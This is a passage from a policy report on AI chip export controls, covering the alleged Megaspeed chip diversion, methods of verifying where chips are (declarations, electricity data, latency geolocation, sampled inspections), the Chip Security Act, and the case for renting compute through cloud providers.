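Corporate records provide firmer evidence of a financial connection. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found that Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and other assets in June 2024 as security to Apex, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. The arrangement was still active in November 2026. A lender can hold such security without using the equipment. Culper Research, an investment firm, alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price,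 so it stood to gain if investors believed the allegation.

Megaspeed says it takes US export law extremely seriously and has hired an American law firm to review its chip inventory and compliance. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity. Even if that accurately describes its business, YTL may not know who uses its tenants' servers. Alibaba did not answer The Straits Times' questions about its dealings with Megaspeed.

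On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister said that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, Reuters reported. The next day his ministry said that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. That investigation might explain what happened to the missing hardware, but it wouldn't show who had used the chips that stayed in Malaysia. Malaysia has required export permits for these chips only since July 2025, so earlier shipments may not have broken its permit rules.

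BIS then added seven companies in the region to its Entity List, among them Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex. Sellers now need a licence to supply them, and BIS is likely to refuse it. The listing reflects the bureau's view that the companies pose a significant risk of diversion, which no court has tested. One of the seven, MSFusion, denies any shareholding link to Megaspeed, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data centres not to host or serve the listed companies. For chips already installed, this advice could matter more than the American listing, because BIS can block new deliveries but can't shut down servers in Johor.

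### Nvidia's changing position

Before 2026, Nvidia usually answered reports of smuggling by saying that it required customers and partners to follow export rules. It also argued that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". In May 2025, Huang went further and said there was no evidence of diversion. That was hard to defend even then, because reporters had already described large smuggling orders and Singapore had charged three men that February over servers containing Nvidia chips.

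By December 2026 senators were questioning Huang in a televised hearing about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about what he knew of diversion. Huang had resigned in November over his alleged ties to a suspected Chinese spy, but had just returned to his post. The board said his return posed no risk to national security and set up a committee to oversee export controls.

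Nvidia has also changed its policy on tracking. On 30 November it announced that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can record where processors are for US government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The software could help show whether a company like Megaspeed still has all its chips, but location data alone wouldn't show whether Alibaba was using them.

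## Checking that chips are where the record says

When a holder secretly moves chips, the register still lists the old address until somebody checks. An authority can ask the holder for a signed statement of where the chips are, compare the number of chips with the building's electricity use, time the chips' replies to a signal, or send an inspector. Inspections cost the most and signed statements the least, so it makes sense to ask every holder for a statement and save most inspections for holders whose statements look wrong.

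### Declarations

The registrar can send each holder a list of its registered chips once or twice a year and ask a named director to confirm in writing where they are. Similarly, Nvidia has begun asking some cloud companies to promise that their chips won't go into data centres in restricted places and that restricted companies won't use them remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, citing CNBC.

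A signed declaration that chips are where the record says is useful because an honest company has to look for its chips before it signs, and prosecutors can use a false statement as evidence. But the declaration does not prove that the chips are there, and people who are already breaking export law may be willing to sign another false document. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China using papers for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore.

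A false declaration can be detected when it contradicts another declaration or record. For example, two companies may claim the same serial number, or a company may declare 2,000 chips at an address where no seller has delivered any. A holder that doesn't reply should get a telephone call. If a holder lies consistently and there are no other records to compare, the declaration will look normal.

### Electricity data

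Malaysia plans to compare the chips that data centres import with the electricity the centres use. To do this, an authority multiplies the number of declared chips by the power each should need, then compares the result with the building's meter readings from the electricity company. At the 1,200 watts per H100 used earlier, 10,000 H100s running at full power would draw 12 megawatts. If the meter never rises above 3 megawatts, most of the chips are either idle or somewhere else.

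The calculation can't show how many chips there are, because chips use much less power when their workload is lighter. Ten thousand H100s that average 60% of full power draw 7.2 megawatts, and so do 6,000 H100s at full power. If an operator sent 1,000 of its 10,000 chips to China, its power consumption would fall by about 10%, but a quiet month could cause the same drop. Tom's Hardware makes the same objection to the Malaysian plan and adds that the plan lacks physical audits.

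An operator could also hide the drop in power use by installing older chips or ordinary servers in the empty space. In a building with several tenants, a single meter may not show which tenant's consumption fell. The authority also needs to know the chip models, since a newer chip can draw far more power than an H100.

Electricity data are better at setting an upper limit on how many chips a site can run. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, lost its contract with a Malaysian data centre in April 2026. The landlord gave Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts to another customer. That is enough power for about 57,000 H100s, so Megaspeed couldn't have run 100,000 there, though the figure doesn't show how many it did run.

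Malaysia also intends to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. This could make the data slightly more useful, because an operator whose chips were gone would have to pay for the unused capacity or give it up, and giving it up would be visible.

### Location by response time

Satellite navigation signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Researchers trying to locate chips have instead concentrated on measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message. The think tank IAPS considers this the most promising approach in its study *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

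A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number to sign and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the server.

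Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a message to a chip registered in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. If the reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The nearest part of China is the island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip isn't in China. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, so it could be in Hainan or in Johor on a slow connection.

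Delays make the possible area larger. Cables rarely run straight, messages wait in queues, and the chip needs time to calculate its signature. A signature that takes 5 milliseconds adds 500 kilometres to the distance limit. The landmark server can send many messages and keep the fastest reply, which removes delays caused by temporary congestion but not those caused by a roundabout cable. Placing more landmark servers near large data centres also helps. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* puts the number needed at 100 to 500, at about $25,000 each a year, so the network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

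Analysts can get a more precise estimate by combining replies to several landmark servers and allowing for typical delays. This estimate is easier to manipulate than the maximum distance. Someone cheating can delay some replies to make the chip appear farther from certain servers, which shifts its estimated position. But nobody can make a signal arrive faster than physics allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass as one within 300 kilometres of Singapore. A cautious authority might assume a signal speed of 300 kilometres per millisecond instead of 200, because radio signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light does through fibre.

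All this assumes that the right chip is answering. If someone extracted the chip's private key, they could put it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would reply promptly while the chip was used in China. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue with the method. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests, but the people running a register would need to know how often two chips among millions look alike.

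Estimating a chip's location from its response time is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That figure comes from Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took it from another news site. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a bill on chip tracking, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometres). The two figures are compatible because CSET's is for the best case.

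Either is good enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen, but less reassuring near a border. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 kilometres from China. The method also couldn't tell two neighbouring data centres apart, so it wouldn't detect a sale to the company next door, and it can't show who is using a chip.

A chip can fail the check by replying too slowly, sending an invalid signature or not replying. A slow reply usually means a poor connection, but an invalid signature is much more suspicious. A missing reply is the hardest result to interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off, in a box or behind a firewall. A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected instead of faking a reply. The authority therefore needs a rule for chips that don't reply, such as treating them as missing after 30 days unless the holder can show where they are. For data centres deliberately cut off from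 the internet, CAIS Action Fund, another supporter of the bill, suggests periodic on-site audits.

Separate tracking devices can follow a shipment before anyone has switched the chips on. I-Connect007 reports that five people in the AI server supply chain said they knew of trackers in Dell and Super Micro shipments, usually in the packaging but in one 2024 case inside the servers. Nvidia says it doesn't put secret trackers in its products. A tracker in the packaging can show that a crate went to the wrong country, but it can't follow the servers once someone has unpacked them.

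### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has developed software that could do part of this work. It announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for running data centres, in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. Nvidia (2026) describes a small program that an operator installs on each server. The program sends Nvidia's cloud service data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory, connections, errors and software versions. The program can't change any settings, and its source code is public. The operator can see its chips, grouped by site, on a dashboard.

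The software estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with servers that Nvidia runs, an Nvidia official said in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia's description of the service gives no figure for the accuracy of these estimates.

A separate function, attestation, checks whether a chip is genuine. The program requests measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with its built-in key. Another Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Operators can run this check daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and unaltered, but not where it is.

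Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but supports attestation only on the last two. This excludes the H100 and H200, Hopper chips that smugglers have often bought. The limit seems to come more from the service than from the hardware, since the H100 has a signing key and Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks with H100s. Without attestation, the authority relies more heavily on a program running on the holder's own server, and a dishonest holder could presumably feed that program false data.

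On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use software called Fleet Intelligence. In Southeast Asia, companies that wanted to become official Nvidia cloud partners reportedly already had to sign up for it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia. He worried about another layer of compliance but would gladly promise to use the software if it helped his customers get chips. Many sellers and buyers will probably see it the same way.

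The requirement has large gaps. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is roughly 1% of the AI chips the company had shipped by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the rule includes or what happens to companies that refuse. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also says Nvidia has disclosed no penalties. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. The requirement also doesn't cover trading companies that buy servers to resell, because they aren't neoclouds, although traders placed or passed on many of the orders in the criminal cases.

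### Inspection and sampling

An inspector can check things that software can't, such as whether a chip that isn't responding is in a storeroom. Inspecting every chip would take too long at a large site, but a random sample is often enough.

Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at a data centre and 100 of them, or 1%, are gone. Each random choice has a 99% chance of falling on a chip that is still there. The chance that 300 choices all do so is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. Smaller losses require many more checks:

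| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 30 |
| 500 | About 60 |
| 100 | About 300 |
| 10 | About 2,600 |

The size of the site makes little difference to the number of checks needed if the same share of chips is missing. Three hundred checks would also detect a 1% loss among a million chips, but that loss would be 10,000 chips. To detect a loss of only 100 chips, the inspector would have to check about 29,500.

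The inspector must choose the sample from the register and then ask to see those chips, because someone who picks chips at random from the racks will never pick one that is missing. For each chip, the inspector reads the serial number and, if possible, has the chip sign a random number. The inspector should ideally disconnect the server from outside networks during this check. Otherwise a replica could pass the random number to the real chip in another country and return that chip's signature.

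These odds change if whole servers are taken. An inspector would naturally check an H100 server's eight chips together, because one command can list them all, so checking 38 servers covers 304 chips. If someone had taken one chip from each of 100 servers, those 38 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding a missing chip. But a smuggler is more likely to take 12 whole servers, or 96 chips, and the 38 checks would then have only about a 31% chance of including one of the 12.

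To get back to 95%, the inspector would need to check about 275 of the 1,250 servers. At five minutes each, that takes 23 hours, or about three working days. Sampling hardly makes sense for 72-chip racks, because 10,000 chips fill only about 139 of them. The inspector can count all the racks and then sample the chips inside.

A single missing chip shouldn't count as a violation. If 5% of chips fail each year and repairs take a month, about 0.4% will be out for repair at any time. Even if the operator is honest, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 71% chance of including at least one absent chip. The operator should be able to produce a repair record for that chip. If it can't, or if a whole server is missing, the inspector has a better reason to widen the sample.

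If a company knows in advance when and where inspectors will visit, it can hide missing chips even from a check of a large sample. Suppose it should have 5,000 chips at each of two sites, but the second has only 4,000. If inspectors announce that they will visit the first site on Monday and the second on Thursday, the company can move 1,000 chips from the first to the second in between, and both sites will pass. Inspectors can prevent this by arriving unannounced, visiting both sites on the same day and revealing the sample only when they are inside. Scher and Thiergart also propose security cameras, which could record chips leaving between visits.

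BIS can inspect only a small share of sites. Its annual reports show roughly 1,000 "end-use checks" a year around 2020, covering everything it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Inspecting each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centres for three days a year would take 165 working days. That is about three-quarters of a year's work for the one officer BIS had in the region in 2025, before any travel, paperwork or visits to other countries. BIS also needs the host government to let its officers in.

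Sellers can help by visiting their customers, and Nvidia says it will continue these visits. But a seller has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, though Bloomberg had reported a gap of about 50,000 chips between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count. Nvidia could help resolve this by giving BIS the serial numbers it found, with dates and addresses. BIS could then recount a random sample.

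### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for AI chips exported from the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence package. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bill had changed little. As of 4 December Congress hadn't passed the package or released its final text, so the details here come from the March version and could still change. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

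*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the March text, which would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the approved site would count, as would estimating a chip's location from its response time. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. The Commerce Department would decide which to require.

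This flexibility means that the Act could produce very different systems, including one in which the department simply takes a company's word for where its chips are. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits needn't be unannounced, and thinks they should be, as some nuclear inspections are. The department can require this when it writes the detailed rules.

The deadlines have become longer since lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025:

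| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

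Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a country of concern, even if they had no proof of smuggling, and would have to include signs of tampering. The text allows reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, because BIS could otherwise receive a report for every chip that broke down.

The March text would apply when a company exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would seem not to be covered until their holders legally reexported or transferred them. The Act would also let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, in effect a register. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory. If it is optional, whether it is kept depends on the department's money and interest.

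### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hoefer (2025) had argued in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the proposal wasn't yet viable.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, gives a different account of what the industry believes. He says that in technical discussions with him, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his claim.

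Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has confirmed the conversations. Nvidia's later actions support him better. The company requires foreign neoclouds to install location-verification software, so it evidently believes the software works at least some of the time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also describes the underlying methods as relatively mature.

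The association has a stronger case when it says "untested". Nvidia reports using its tool on 100,000 chips, but most of the customers involved have no reason to cheat, so this doesn't show what would happen if a smuggler with physical access to thousands of chips tried to extract their keys. It looks feasible now to tell which country a cooperative customer's chips are in, but it may not be feasible to do so reliably when a state's engineers are trying to defeat the check. The March text would let the department require audits instead, and people already know how to count servers, so the claim that the whole bill is infeasible is hard to accept.

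Some buyers also fear that tracking would give the United States a way into their systems. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about this. Nvidia denies that its chips have back doors, and its first announcement said they contained no hardware tracking or "kill switches" that would let somebody disable them remotely. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill rules out any interpretation that would require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops chips working outside a permitted area. Publishing the source code helps address concerns about the software, but it won't reassure a buyer who distrusts the chip itself.

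### After a mismatch

Suppose 400 of the 8,000 H100s registered at a Norwegian data centre stop answering on a Monday. Most such failures will be innocent, so the authority should begin with the quickest checks:

1. On the same day, repeat the signal from another landmark server and see what the 400 chips have in common. If they are in 50 servers connected to the same network switch, the switch has probably failed.
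2. Ask the owner and the data centre separately what happened, and give them a few days to produce repair records, sale documents or photographs with serial numbers. Compare their answers with the register and the sellers' reports.
3. Look at the electricity data. A loss of 400 chips is only 5% of the total, so the meter probably won't settle the matter. If 4,000 chips had gone silent, it might.
4. If the explanation doesn't hold up, visit without notice. Inspectors should look for those 50 servers first and then take a random sample of the other 950, because an owner that has lied about some chips may have lied about more.
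5. Mark any chips that remain missing as unaccounted for and keep their records open. Tell the maker, so that it can raise the alarm if someone sends one in for repair.
6. Ask sellers to suspend deliveries to the owner and to other companies under the same control, find out who last handled the chips, and pass the evidence to prosecutors if it points to a crime.

The authority should set the deadlines for these steps in advance. Lorries can take 50 servers out of the country in a day, and an owner that can spend two months arguing over what counts as a reasonable explanation has time to sell the rest.

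Even a well-run investigation may not recover the chips, and any that stay missing will keep working for whoever has them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. A stolen chip would then be worth much less, but buyers would have to accept the kind of remote control that Nvidia has promised not to build.

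## Giving access through data centres instead of selling hardware

The operating licence that Bill Foster proposes would let a government stop a chip from working after it had been sold. A company that rents out chips can already cut off a customer's access, because it keeps the chips itself. Some researchers therefore want governments to steer AI developers towards renting computing power over a network, which the industry calls infrastructure-as-a-service, instead of buying hardware.

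*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) made this case in a comment to BIS. Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. At the time, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy, and the paper advised BIS not to ban this outright. It recommended that BIS identify the largest customers, deny large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, and let the others keep renting from American providers, who could monitor them and cut them off if necessary.

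### The argument, step by step

Renting out chips reduces the number of places an authority has to watch. If a seller delivers 5,000 chips to 50 customers, inspectors may have 50 addresses to visit. If those customers rent instead, all 5,000 chips can stay in one building. The authority still has to identify the 50 customers, but now from the provider's records instead of from delivery addresses.

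Providers already measure how much their customers use, because they charge by the chip-hour. A customer that runs 1,000 H100s day and night for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. Multiplying these by the chip's peak speed gives the most work they could have done:

720,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second = about 2.6 × 10^24 operations

An authority can calculate this without seeing the customer's code or data. The result is an upper limit, since chips rarely run at peak speed. It covers only one provider and doesn't distinguish one large training run from a thousand small jobs. A customer that leases a whole cluster for three years may pay the same whether the chips are busy or idle, in which case its bill shows only the cluster's size.

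An authority can use billing records only if it asks for them. Heim and Egan suggested in 2023 that the Commerce Department collect regional totals from American providers every six months. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still working out how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas.

The next claim is that a provider can reduce or end access at any time. This is technically easy, because disabling an account locks the customer out within minutes. Getting the provider to do it may be harder, because it would lose income and the customer might sue. An authority also needs the legal power to require it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing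 to the user. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over such services. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted by early November.

BIS issued its remote-access rule without waiting for the bill. It also claimed that an older rule had always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals significant but contestable, and a provider ordered to cut off a valuable customer might well challenge them.

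Finally, the hardware stays with an operator that the authority can hold to account. A large cloud company is easy to find, has assets to cover a fine and needs new chips every year. Renting removes the risk that a customer will move the chips, but a dishonest operator can still do so. Megaspeed also rented out computing power, and it is suspected of diverting far more chips than most customers could buy.

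*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud providers four jobs: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. Providers earn their money from the customers they would be policing, so someone would also have to check the providers.

### A thousand chips sold and a thousand rented

Suppose a company outside the United States gets the use of 1,000 H100s in March and promises not to work for anyone on the Entity List. On 1 June it breaks that promise and starts a 90-day training run for a blacklisted Chinese company. On 16 July, halfway through the run, an employee tells BIS. The company might have bought the chips for about $30 million and kept them in its own building, or it might be renting them from a large American provider.

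| Question | Chips sold | Chips rented |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows what before the tip? | The seller knows the buyer and the delivery address | The provider knows the customer, the site and the chip-hours |
| What can BIS do? | Block further sales, seek fines or prosecution, ask the local government to seize the chips | Have the provider suspend access, then seek fines or prosecution |
| How soon does the training stop? | In months, if the local government helps | Within days, if the provider cooperates |
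| What hardware does the customer keep? | 1,000 chips, unless somebody seizes them | None |
| What model does the customer keep? | Probably the finished one | Any unfinished copy it has downloaded |

If the company owns the chips, BIS can put it on the Entity List, which makes it hard for the company to buy more. But the chips it already has keep working, and the training finishes at the end of August. If 5% of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, about 860 will still work after three years. Over those three years, the chips could do about 11 times as much work as the forbidden training run.

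If the company rents, the provider can compare the tip with its own records, which show 1,000 chips in heavy use since 1 June. It suspends the account and can offer the chips to somebody else the next day, without anyone having to find, move or destroy equipment. The provider can restore access if the employee was wrong, so an authority can reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need to seize $30 million of equipment.

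Suspending the account doesn't remove a model that the customer has already downloaded. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model in case of a fault, and this customer may have stored one elsewhere. If the tip had arrived in September, the customer could have had the finished model. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits in the memory of three H100s, which a second-hand dealer could supply. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some advanced models, but Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 rule removed that control.

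The outcome is less certain if the provider is a Malaysian neocloud. The November rule requires a licence when a data centre supplies more than about 760 H100s to companies based in Macau or certain countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. A data centre also needs a licence to start doing this with chips it already has. The customer in the example isn't Chinese, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers renting computing power to train models for companies in those countries.

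But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot disable an account in Malaysia. It can threaten the neocloud with penalties and refuse it new chips, which matters much less to a company that is about to close than to one that wants to grow. BIS says data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule was published have 90 days to get a licence, which is enough time to complete the entire training run in the example.

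### Who controls a shared building

Putting chips in fewer buildings doesn't necessarily put them under the control of fewer companies. A colocation data centre might have 12 tenants, each renting out its own servers to 20 customers. The building would then serve 240 customers, but the landlord would have contracts only with the 12 tenants. The landlord can read the electricity meters and see who enters the building, but it doesn't run the tenants' servers and may never learn their customers' names.

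Malaysia's government has faced this problem. The Straits Times reports that Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that colocation operators "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users". He thought the new American rule would mainly affect AI data centres and colocation arrangements with restricted chips, especially those with Chinese customers.

A landlord also has only crude ways to intervene, because it can't close one user's account. It can cut off the tenant's power, but that would stop the other 19 customers' work as well. Or it can end the lease, but then the tenant takes its servers away and the authority has to find them again.

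Resale has the same effect. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and offers them to its own customers, the neocloud may know only that Microsoft is using them. A single company can also control chips in many buildings, so the November rule counts "linked data centres", separate sites that operate as one pool, as a single site. A provider therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's 1,000 chips between two linked buildings.

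A rule meant to centralise control should therefore place the main duties on the company that can open and close user accounts, whoever owns the building. The landlord can still report its tenants' names and power use.

### Ways to bring the shift about

Governments can make it easier for trusted operators to get chips. In October 2024, BIS introduced the Data Center Validated End User scheme, which let approved data centres abroad receive AI chips without a separate licence for every shipment (Federal Register, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

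In return, the operator had to tell BIS in its application about its current and potential customers, any dealings with blacklisted organisations, how much computing power each use would need, and its plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. The operator had to accept inspections by American officials, and its government had to give assurances about how the technology would be used. BIS could also limit how much computing power the operator supplied to countries of concern.

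After approval, the operator would report twice a year on which chips it had, when they arrived, how it was using them and who its customers were. It could move chips within the country only between its own approved sites. The scheme combined a small register with inspections and customer checks, and operators had a commercial reason to take part.

The data-centre scheme didn't last long enough to provide much evidence that it made chips more secure. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split it into a universal version and a national version, with limits on how much computing power operators could install or where, according to Mondaq. Basic security duties were due to begin a year later, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026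 it removed the data-centre scheme. An older, general scheme for validated end users remains, National Law Review reports. The data-centre scheme is still a useful model for an application form.

BIS now favours particular operators in other ways. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and listed American companies receive advanced chips in the country without a licence. Others can apply, and BIS considers their compliance record. The November rule's exemption for American-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other countries is simpler, but depends on where the parent company is based, not on how well the chips are guarded.

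Sellers can be stricter than the law. Some have told neoclouds that they won't supply Nvidia chips if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This would exclude even a Chinese start-up that wanted to rent eight chips, far below the legal threshold.

Governments can attract researchers to shared machines by subsidising access. Britain's Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, gives researchers computing time without charging commercial prices. A university group with enough time there has less reason to buy its own servers. But the machine holds a tiny share of the world's AI chips, and public computing on this scale won't change where large companies train their models.

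Minimum security standards would move chips into larger data centres less directly, by raising the cost per chip for small hosts. Suppose guards, monitoring and audits cost any host $2 million a year. A host with 1,000 chips would pay $2,000 per chip each year, while one with 100,000 would pay $20. Many small hosts would close or move their servers into a larger data centre.

The United States set standards of this kind in January 2026, when it allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the law firm Pillsbury also lists physical security among the requirements. American officials would have to rely heavily on a Chinese buyer's own checks. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Nvidia has since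 said it is no longer shipping H200s, so officials may not learn how well those checks work.

A government could also order owners to move their chips into approved buildings, though none seems to have done so. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require this for all but the smallest clusters. A democratic government that tried it in peacetime would probably face claims for compensation and objections from hospitals and others that keep sensitive data on their own premises.

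### Objections to concentration

Five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and rules that favour trusted operators could help them keep competitors out. Microsoft, with its lawyers, could have prepared an application for the Data Center Validated End User scheme much more easily than a neocloud with 30 employees. Supporters can reply that anyone who meets published standards should qualify, but that helps small companies only if they can afford to meet the standards. Small companies could share an approved building and its guards, but this brings back the problem of colocation.

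Other countries have reason to fear dependence on American companies. Under the rule for the Emirates, the two approved local companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The Diffusion Rule would have put India, Israel, Poland and dozens of other countries in a middle group with national limits. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that a BIS-certified company there could get more than six times its country's normal allowance.

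These countries already depend on the United States to buy chips. But a hospital in Brazil that owns its servers can keep using them if American policy changes, while one that rents from an American provider might lose access overnight. A Brazilian provider under Brazilian law would reduce this risk, but it would also give American officials less of the control that makes renting attractive to them. Probably no design would completely satisfy both governments.

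Heim and Egan argue that controls can rely on billing data, which providers already have, so customers give up no further privacy. This is convincing if the authority only wants to know how much computing power a customer uses. BIS wanted more information from its validated data centres, including lists of customers and descriptions of how they used the chips. A drug company could reasonably worry that such a report would reveal a new project.

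A high reporting threshold would exempt most researchers. Heim and Egan estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million on rented chips in 2023, far more than almost any university could afford. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing what their customers' programs do. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder to check a customer's stated purpose, and Heim and Egan admit that such checks are already difficult.

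Whether renting costs more than buying depends on how steadily the customer needs the chips. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, rent would equal the $30,000 price of an H100 after 6,000 hours, or 250 days of constant use. An owner also pays for servers, electricity and staff, so rent would take longer than that to exceed the full cost of owning. Rental prices have also changed since 2023. A team that needs 1,000 chips for two months a year would pay about $7.2 million in rent, compared with $30 million to buy them. A rule that forced everyone to rent would be hardest on companies that use their chips all year.

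Concentration also creates a larger target for spies and saboteurs. Large hosts can afford better defences, but a successful attack on one does more damage. Suppose 100 small owners each have one model and a 5% chance of losing it to thieves in a given year. On average, they would lose five models a year. If they all moved to one host with a 1% annual chance of a break-in that exposed all 100 models, the average would fall to one. A government might accept the risk of losing every model at once in return for fewer losses on average, or it might spread the most sensitive models among several hosts.

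### Renting or domestic chips?

The remaining objection is that customers who can't get American chips will help build competing ones. Chinese companies have now faced limits on both buying and renting chips, so their behaviour gives some idea of how strong this effect is.

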